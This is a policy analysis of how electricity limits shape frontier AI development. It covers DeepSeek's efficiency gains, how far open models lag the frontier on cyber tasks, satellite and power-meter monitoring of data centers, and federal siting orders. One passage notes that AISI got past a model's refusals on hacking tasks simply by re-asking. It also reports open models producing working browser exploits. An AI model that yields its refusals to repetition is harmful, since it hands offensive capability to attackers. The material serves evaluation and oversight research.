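Gulf states have money and energy, and they can buy American chips with Washington's permission. But hosting compute isn't the same as controlling it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent it remotely. Abu Dhabi's G42 owns Stargate UAE, for example, but OpenAI will use it. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now.

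An American power shortage would push more projects like this abroad. The host government would gain influence because it could threaten to cut the power or seize the site. But it would still depend on the United States for new chips and on American companies for the leading models. It could lead in AI only by keeping the compute for its own developers, which would give Washington a reason to stop chip exports. War is a risk too. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

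### Fewer developers and safety

If an electricity shortage left only a few frontier developers, they could more easily agree on safety rules, because fewer pairs of companies would have to trust each other. There are three such pairs among three companies, compared with 45 among ten. Governments could also supervise them more closely with the same number of inspectors. A regulator could already cover most of the world's AI compute by requiring five cloud owners, all American, to report their largest customers.

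Having fewer rivals doesn't always make the race less intense, though. Two equally strong companies may feel more pressure than a clear leader with ten distant followers, because either could lose first place by pausing briefly. Renting capacity adds to that pressure, since a company that has promised up to $15 billion a year for chips would presumably have to keep paying if it stopped training for safety reasons.

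Having fewer AI developers would also weaken outside checks on them. Independent researchers need compute to test a company's claims, and they would be among the first to lose it in a shortage. Competitors expose each other's failures, and customers can leave a developer that behaves badly, but only if another one has the capacity to serve them. If two companies used two thirds of the electricity for American AI, they would have great influence over which businesses and public agencies got advanced AI. They would also gain political influence, and the governments meant to supervise them might come to depend on their services.

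Competition with China complicates any agreement to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead China. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, puts that lead at about six and a half months. The mild power shortage would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by an estimated six months. If the shortage didn't slow China too, it would use up nearly the whole lead, leaving little time for a deliberate pause.

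If the American frontier slowed, Chinese progress would probably slow too. Chinese developers use American chips and learn from American models and published methods, so they would have less to copy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that Americans often mistake China's resources for useful AI capability. Horinger is a good example, because it has too few chips for its electricity supply to be as threatening as it looks.

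## DeepSeek and whether efficiency-led progress spreads dangerous capability faster

A power shortage could leave frontier development to a few companies and still give more people access to advanced AI. Developers who can't get more electricity have a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute, and people with small budgets can use those methods too. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has had to work around American limits on chip exports.

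### What DeepSeek made cheaper

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model it had trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The chips would have drawn about 3.5 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, the figure Epoch AI assumed for the H100 in 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs no better.

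Most of that difference comes from mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Using every parameter on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training actually took 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies that each token used about 37 billion parameters. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many, which matches the ratio of their chip-hours. DeepSeek made further savings by using 8-bit arithmetic. It also compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory, which made V3 cheaper to run.

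DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million is the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out experiments, salaries and the price of buying a cluster. If final training runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, its research compute cost about $24 million to $46 million, still less than 1% of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

V3 was roughly on trend. Released 21 months after the original GPT-4, it scored seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about a sixth of the training compute. This means the compute needed for a given score fell just under threefold a year, or somewhat more after allowing for V3's better score. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by putting V3's size into ordinary scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million chip-hours.

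In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1-preview. By comparison, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

DeepSeek described R1's methods and published its weights, the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. By August 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI had released open models that scored within four points of R1's May update. Each had used 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek. These companies may have developed some of the same methods independently, so the results don't show how much they learned from R1.

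### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek's next large model, V4 Pro, was less advanced than DeepSeek's own tests suggested. Those tests put it level with American models that were two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used some unpublished tests and found V4 Pro about eight months behind.

In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Its record of earlier text needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's. The saving is especially useful in China, where a shortage of this memory limits chip production. DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash better than V4 Pro and has moved V4 Pro's customers to it.

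DeepSeek still needs more chips despite its efficiency. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours in October, which some experts blamed on too little compute. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that an updated V4.1-Flash scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

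### The access effect and the performance effect

The same efficiency gain helps small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can build a given capability because it costs less. There is also a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more capability, so the largest developers can build more capable systems.

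Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone, and a small, a medium and a large developer have 1, 10 and 1,000 units of compute. If nobody adds compute, the medium developer needs a hundredfold efficiency gain to match what the large one can build today, which takes 4.2 years. The small developer needs a thousandfold gain, which takes 6.3 years. The large developer keeps its lead because its efficiency improves at the same rate.

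Suppose some dangerous capability takes 27,000 units with today's methods, so nobody can build it yet. The table shows when each developer could build it. In the second row, the small and medium developers double their compute every year and the large one triples it. The third row repeats this with the large developer's compute frozen.

| Compute | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer | Time between large and medium | Large developer's effective compute relative to medium, after 3 years |
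|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds any | 3.0 years | 7.2 years | 9.3 years | 4.2 years | 100 times |
| All grow, the large developer fastest | 1.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 338 times |
| Only the large developer is frozen | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 12.5 times |

Freezing the large developer's compute delays the first discovery of the capability but doesn't help the others reach it any sooner. This halves the time governments and security teams have to prepare between discovery and spread. If only the large developer's power were frozen, and better chips still raised its compute by 40% a year, they would have 2.1 years.

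The effect of a power cap therefore depends on whose growth it stops. A legal limit on the largest data centers would resemble the last row. A market shortage would probably have the opposite effect, because the leaders can outbid smaller developers for power. The spread would be slowest if a freeze stopped everyone's compute from growing.

These results are based on efficiency continuing to improve at the same rate. If a cap left leading developers with too little compute for experiments, efficiency might improve more slowly and everyone would wait longer. But if the cap led them to focus on methods that need less compute, and they published the results, capabilities would spread faster. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the medium developer in the last two rows would need 3.2 years instead of 4.4.

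### How far open models lag

Followers have caught up much faster than in this example. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier. Moonshot used about 1/86 as much training compute. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a reduction that large would take about four years. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. But followers can also learn from published methods and from the outputs of leading models, which the example leaves out.

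Several organisations have measured the lag directly. Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January to May 2026 and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate for cyber skills.

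| Source | Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

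The four-month figure is probably too low. It rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, not just come within the margin of error. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. And closed developers sometimes don't release their best models, so comparisons leave them out.

AISI tested whole attacks on only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. On the main network, which requires a 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older. The gap was smaller on the short tasks, where V4 Pro was five months behind.

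It isn't clear whether open models are catching up with closed ones or falling further behind. Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's measure of the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI's comparison doesn't show whether open models can match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

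Open models also seem to have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. If so, an open model a few months behind the frontier is worth more to both businesses and attackers now than it was in 2025.

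### The falling price of a fixed capability

Capable models are now cheap enough to run that cost would stop few attackers. AISI compared the cost of using pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. The difference was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12.

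Some of the 45-fold difference reflects Anthropic's high prices. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. The 45-fold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much cheaper the underlying computing had become.

CAISI listed DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens in spring 2026. V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). If DeepSeek is right that the newer model is better, the price of V4 Pro's level of capability fell three- to sixfold in about five months.

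People can also run open models on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI models from a year or less before. A home computer with such a card needs no special electricity supply, so a cap on data-center power would barely affect its owner.

### What could block the spread

Leading developers now publish much less than before. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery. Secrecy can therefore give a leader more time, but it does little once another capable developer publishes something similar, as DeepSeek did with R1.

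Methods that work best at large scale would help small developers less, even if everyone knew them. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models, the medium developer in the example would take 11 years instead of four to reach a hundredfold gain.

Leaders can also make their models harder to copy. Followers often train on a leading model's answers, so the leader can hide the model's reasoning, close suspicious accounts or offer the strongest model only to trusted customers. These measures would slow followers most if training on the leader's answers is a large part of why they progress so quickly. But a company that sells its model to millions of people can't easily tell which of them are collecting answers for training.

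Keeping weights closed would probably be the most effective barrier. The measured lag is short because a few companies spend millions of dollars training models and then give them away. An individual who had to train a comparable model from scratch would wait years longer. The companies could stop, and Alibaba already withholds the weights of some models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. A power shortage might encourage others to do the same, since paying customers help cover the cost of scarce computing. However, nearly all of them would have to stop to make a difference, because one strong open model is enough to spread the capability, and nobody can recall it after people have downloaded it.

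### Safeguards that depend on large compute

Some AI rules apply only to models that took more than a set amount of compute to train. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 exceeds that threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Kimi K2.5 does not at 5.8 × 10²⁴, even though it scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

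With efficiency improving threefold a year, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²³ within three years to keep covering the same capability. DeepSeek's V3 cluster could do that much training in about a week, so the rule would apply to far more developers, many of them hard to find. Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would keep the number of developers manageable, but smaller developers could then build capabilities that were recently at the frontier without supervision.

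Pilz and colleagues still favor supervising the largest users of compute, because those developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. The developers can test for these capabilities, warn governments and use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. This works less well if a power cap stops only the leaders from growing, because others then catch up sooner. Catching up also makes a long pause harder to sustain. Pilz and colleagues warn that more developers become able to build the dangerous models while the leaders wait, so the pause would eventually need global coordination and strict control of compute.

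Compute controls remain useful against harm that requires running many copies of a model, since thousands of copies still need a data center, but they do little to prevent a single attack. AISI estimates that running V4 Pro through one of its simulated network attacks costs $1.19. V4 Pro occasionally refused the shorter hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

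For biological weapons, governments can also control laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A hacker needs little besides a computer, so defenders have to repair their systems faster than open models improve.

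## Power plants and construction sites as early warning of larger AI systems

A company that wants to train a much larger model needs a data center and a power supply, which take years to build and are visible from above long before the chips arrive. Governments could monitor this construction to prepare for more capable AI or to check that companies are keeping an agreement to limit compute.

### How early each sign appears

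Power equipment gives the longest notice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that gas turbines, and the transformers that connect generators to the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A whole gas plant used to take about two years and now takes at least four. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine, take four to six years in some regions.

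| Sign | Time before operation | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of a combined-cycle plant | 4 to 6 years | How much firm power a region may gain, but not who will use it |
| Order for a large turbine or transformer | 3 to 4 years | The buyer and the size, but often not the site |
| Land clearing for a data center | 1 to 2 years | The location and rough extent |
| Application for an air permit | 8 to 22 months in the cases below | The number and size of generators, and often the building plans |
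| Finished roof | About 5 months | Which building will open next |
| Cooling equipment in place | 3 to 4 months | How much power the computers can use |

A turbine order can point to the wrong AI company. In June 2025 Crusoe, which builds data centers for several AI developers, ordered 19 gas turbines without saying where they would go. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* suggests that most or all of them could be for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, because Crusoe's turbine orders add up to about the 1.2 GW planned there. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 19 turbines of the same family, totaling about 665 MW, at Goodnight, another Crusoe campus in Texas, which Epoch AI lists under Google DeepMind. If these are the same turbines, the order was good evidence that some AI company's computing would grow but poor evidence of which company's.

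On-site plants also give less warning than grid plants, because developers choose smaller generators that they can install quickly. Crusoe built 360 megawatts of gas generation at Abilene in 13 months, according to Cleanview.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization estimates a site's computing capacity from the outside. Epoch AI first has to find the site, usually through news reports, company announcements or other databases, which may give only a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the county and confirmed that it had found them by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

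Three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Cooling is the most useful for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The calculation is

power for computing = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity by measuring its size, counting its fans, and comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

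Epoch AI then divides the electrical power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and networking. If it doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases and assumes that chips begin running about three months after they are sold. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, for a total of 127,000 H100-equivalents.

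Substations, generators and permits provide checks on power estimates. Six estimates of the total power of one Abilene building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At sites where other evidence provided a reference figure, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those reference figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

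Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work at New Carlisle, where Amazon cools the computers with outside air and has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on finished roofs, generators, permits and reports about the chips.

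Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power, because observers can't see the chips. In late 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected compute of one site with Huawei chips from 222,000 to 151,000 H100-equivalents after revising the mix of chips, while the site's projected power fell only from 457 to 453 megawatts. A site's compute can also grow much faster than its power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's compute will rise 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028 while its power rises 1.7-fold.

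### What was visible at Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, almost 16 months before the first building opened. Crusoe began putting up the first two buildings that September, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. By December the first building had its outer shell, and Crusoe had ordered ten turbines for a gas plant and was clearing land for it. In January 2025 Crusoe applied for the plant's air permit. An observer could have known by then that a large data center with hundreds of megawatts of its own power was eight months from opening.

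In late June 2025, satellite images showed chillers, the machines that remove heat, beside Building 1. Oracle, which owns the site's chips, had begun delivering them that month. Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully working by September 26. Images from that day also showed a roof on Building 4, some of Building 3's chillers, and a one-gigawatt substation under construction. The site didn't reach its full 824 megawatts of power for computing until about November 2026, so the substation indicated the site's eventual scale more than a year in advance.

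Opening dates were harder to judge. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase, two buildings, was live. But trucks and construction equipment were still around the second building, and Epoch AI dates its opening to December. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished, though few cars were parked beside them. Oracle wrote in late April that 200 megawatts were operating, which meant that only the first two buildings were running.

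Forecasts made in November 2025 had a similar problem. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass one gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Its later estimates imply that New Carlisle did so in about March, Colossus 2 between April and August, and Abilene around November, two to six months later than forecast. A government that relied on the forecasts would have been ready too early, which is better than being ready too late.

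### The largest sites to 2028

In November 2026 Epoch AI projected these capacities for the largest sites already under construction:

| Site | Planned computing power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 1,750 megawatts | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 megawatts | 2028 |
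| Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |

The site with the most power won't necessarily have the most compute. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Hyperion and 1.7 million for New Carlisle, although New Carlisle will use more electricity. The two sites will use different chips.

Some of these dates come from simple comparisons with earlier buildings. In May 2026, foundations were visible for New Carlisle's last 14 buildings, and Amazon filed an air permit for their generators. The earlier buildings had taken 22 months from a similar stage, so Epoch AI estimated March 2028 for these. Plans can change in that time. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027, but it now expects the second quarter of 2028.

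The images of Project Jupiter were consistent with a delay but didn't show its main causes. Cleanview found no buildings going up seven months after construction began, whereas Crusoe had finished its first building shell at Abilene within about six months. By late June, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reported structural work but no finished roofs. Only regulatory filings showed the disputes over the pipeline and the air permit.

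### Following the generators

A second method starts from the power supply, using SemiAnalysis's grid model, which includes 40,000 generators. To predict when a planned plant will open, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compare satellite images of it with records of how long similar projects took. Construction of a gas plant due in 2027 should already be well advanced, so the method is good at showing how much planned grid power won't be available over the next two years.

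Plans for a new power plant are limited evidence about AI in particular, because the plant may supply factories or homes. Many planned plants also never open. In PJM, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing full connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. The main reasons were permit denials, supply delays and lack of financing. Even a signed agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a plant under construction.

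The two methods work best together. If a company is putting up buildings in a region with no spare capacity and has no generators of its own, the site will probably open late. Utilities can miss their dates too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers.

### False alarms and blind spots

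Requests for grid connections, such as the 410 GW in Texas, far exceed what developers will build. A developer can request power for one project from several utilities and build wherever it gets the best offer, so the total counts some projects more than once.

Company announcements can mislead as well. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks earlier, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. In January 2026 Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images suggested it had about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

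Some real projects may not appear in connection queues. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid, so an observer who watched only the grid would overlook it, though its turbines and permits would still be visible. Smaller sites are much easier to overlook. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database focuses on sites that will have at least 100 megawatts, and some of the missing compute is in smaller sites.

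An observer may also know a site's size without knowing who will use it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. The user can also change during construction. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

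Finally, a developer can use the same data center to train a new model or to serve customers with an old one. Without building anything new, it could make its next training run several times larger by moving chips from serving customers to training.

### Warning governments of the next step

Governments can use construction to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of single-site training runs over the next year or two. Epoch AI's record of Hyperion begins in December 2024, about three years before Epoch expects the first chips to start running there. Training and testing a model would take several more months. That is enough time for a government to recruit specialists, prepare tests for dangerous capabilities and improve the security of important networks.

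Developers can exceed this ceiling by linking several sites. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expected in 2025 that developers would mostly keep training at single sites for the next two years, since those sites were growing fast enough.

Software progress is a bigger gap in the warning. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and Hyperion may have 3.7 million in January 2028, so compute at the largest site would grow 3.3-fold in 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency also improved three- to sixfold a year, it would multiply effective compute by another 5 to 15 over the same period, for a total rise of 17- to 49-fold. Satellite images would show only the 3.3-fold growth in hardware. From the construction, governments could expect a considerably stronger model in 2028, but they would still have to test it to learn whether it could design a weapon or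 run a company.

### Verifying a limit on compute

Enforcing an agreement requires stronger evidence than giving a warning, because a false accusation could destroy the agreement. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If all 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 were exactly at a legal limit, about 17 estimates would fall outside that range. If errors were equally likely in both directions, eight or nine sites would appear to exceed the limit by more than 40% despite complying with it.

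Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. It proposes using them as one part of a larger system and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs satellite analysts to help monitor nuclear sites. But it accepts that images can't show what happens inside a building. The cooling equipment shows only how much heat a site could remove, because an ordinary image doesn't reveal how fast the fans are turning.

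Thermal images might show whether a site is running, because data halls, chillers and substations all give off heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across. The federation suggests thermal imaging as a subject for future research, so inspectors couldn't yet rely on it to measure a site's power use.

A power meter would be more precise and could prove that some training runs did not happen. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. A new, well-run site would need about 100 megawatts for 100 days to do a run that large. If the meter showed an average of 10 megawatts over that time, the site probably did about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if its chips ran at full theoretical output instead of the usual 40%, and 8-bit arithmetic doubled their speed, the site would have reached only half the limit.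 Inspectors would need to update this calculation as chips improved.

A high power reading proves much less than a low one. A site that averaged 100 megawatts might have been used to train one banned model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions. At a one-gigawatt site, the banned run would need only a tenth of the site's power.

Rapid changes in power use might help inspectors recognise training, because thousands of chips working on one model can start and stop calculating together. But a company that wanted to hide training could smooth out those changes with batteries, as xAI did at Colossus 1 for engineering reasons. It could also run part of a site on generators that bypass the utility's meter, although the extra heat would still have to leave the building.

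A power limit also wouldn't stop owners from installing more efficient chips, which could roughly double a site's compute in two years. To detect this, inspectors would have to count and identify the chips. They would also have to look for smaller sites, since a developer could spread the equivalent of Colossus 2 over ten sites, each below Epoch AI's usual tracking threshold.

A ban on building new large data centers would be much easier to verify. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, and clearing land for a gigawatt campus is hard to hide. Inspectors could detect a violation more than a year before the site opened, which would give governments time to stop it.

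## Executive Order 14141 and safety conditions on federal land and grid access

Data center developers need land, permits and usually a grid connection. Governments control much of this, and they could grant it only to AI companies that agree to protect and test their models. President Biden tried this on January 14, 2025, with Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). President Trump revoked it six months later, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it.

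### What the order demanded and offered

Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could build frontier AI data centers, meaning ones able to produce a model about as good as the world's best. The departments had until June 30, 2025 to choose the companies, and the data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do at the site and how they would control access to it. The winners' leases would then include these duties:

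- Companies had to follow government standards for protecting their buildings, supply chains, computers and model weights. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules for computing hardware on its land, with penalties, and the Energy Department would apply the same rules as far as the law allowed.
- Data-center owners and operators had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to cooperate on evaluating models for serious risks. The agreement covered any model that someone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site.
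- Companies had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and to limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- Companies had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and to offer the government access on terms no worse than the market's.

Other duties had little to do with the safety of AI models. Companies had to obtain enough new clean power to match the site's electricity use hour by hour, pay all costs including market rent, plan to offer spare compute to startups, and buy some American-made chips or help them qualify for use.

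In return, companies could lease federal land and own what they built on it. Federal agencies would speed up permitting, aiming to issue all the permits needed for construction by the end of 2025. They would assign staff to the environmental reviews and carry out one broad review that later ones could reuse. The Energy Department would find places where the grid had unused connections and work with grid companies on upgrades. It could also buy and resell transformers. Agencies with lending powers would check whether they could finance the projects.

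The order required evaluations but didn't say what would happen if testers found a dangerous capability, and it gave the institute no power to stop a training run or delay a release. The departments could also leave out any lease term they thought would harm national security or the public interest.

A developer could avoid some of the duties by training its most dangerous model in a private data center, because the agreement would then cover the model only if a copy was later brought to the federal site. A company that rented chips at the federal site might not be bound at all, because the duties applied to companies with a government contract. The company renting out the chips would have signed the evaluation agreement, but it might have no right to hand over a customer's model.

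### What replaced it

Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes Biden's order and contains no requirement to evaluate models or secure AI laboratories. It offers federal land, faster permits and financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or meet one of several other tests. It also drops the clean-power requirement, so gas turbines and coal equipment now qualify for help.

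The main public condition on these projects is now the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise that data centers won't raise other customers' electricity rates. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), about a campus in Paducah, Kentucky, cites the pledge but doesn't mention any requirement to test AI models.

In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. By July 2026, private partners had come forward for large projects on at least three former nuclear sites. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* describes the Savannah River project, and Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes the one at Portsmouth.

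| Site | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Includes 9.2 GW of gas | Partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP announced in March 2026; AEP began planning a transmission route |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | About 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Engineering company Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
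| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Investment firm Brookfield chosen; announced in July 2026 |

The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031 and the developers say 2032, both at least three years after Biden's target. In July, Kentucky's utility regulator had yet to approve the power contract and Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the data center, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The duties in Biden's order might not have covered an AI developer that rented space from Brookfield.

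*AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, examines 12 military sites and compares them with 17 Energy Department sites. Almost none had enough existing generation for a one-gigawatt data center. At that scale, the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as building the data center. A federal lease therefore gives a developer a place to build but rarely a quick supply of power, which helps explain why these projects take so long.

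### Conditions on the Texas grid

Texas already attaches conditions to grid connections, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law on large electricity users, requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, and prove that they control a site (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

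State officials are now turning the law into a standard contract. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes the November 2026 draft, which would require data centers to report their water and energy use and let officials audit them. In some circumstances, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could give a customer's capacity to someone else. The contract therefore has much of what a safety agreement would need, including disclosure, inspection and a penalty short of cutting off the power.

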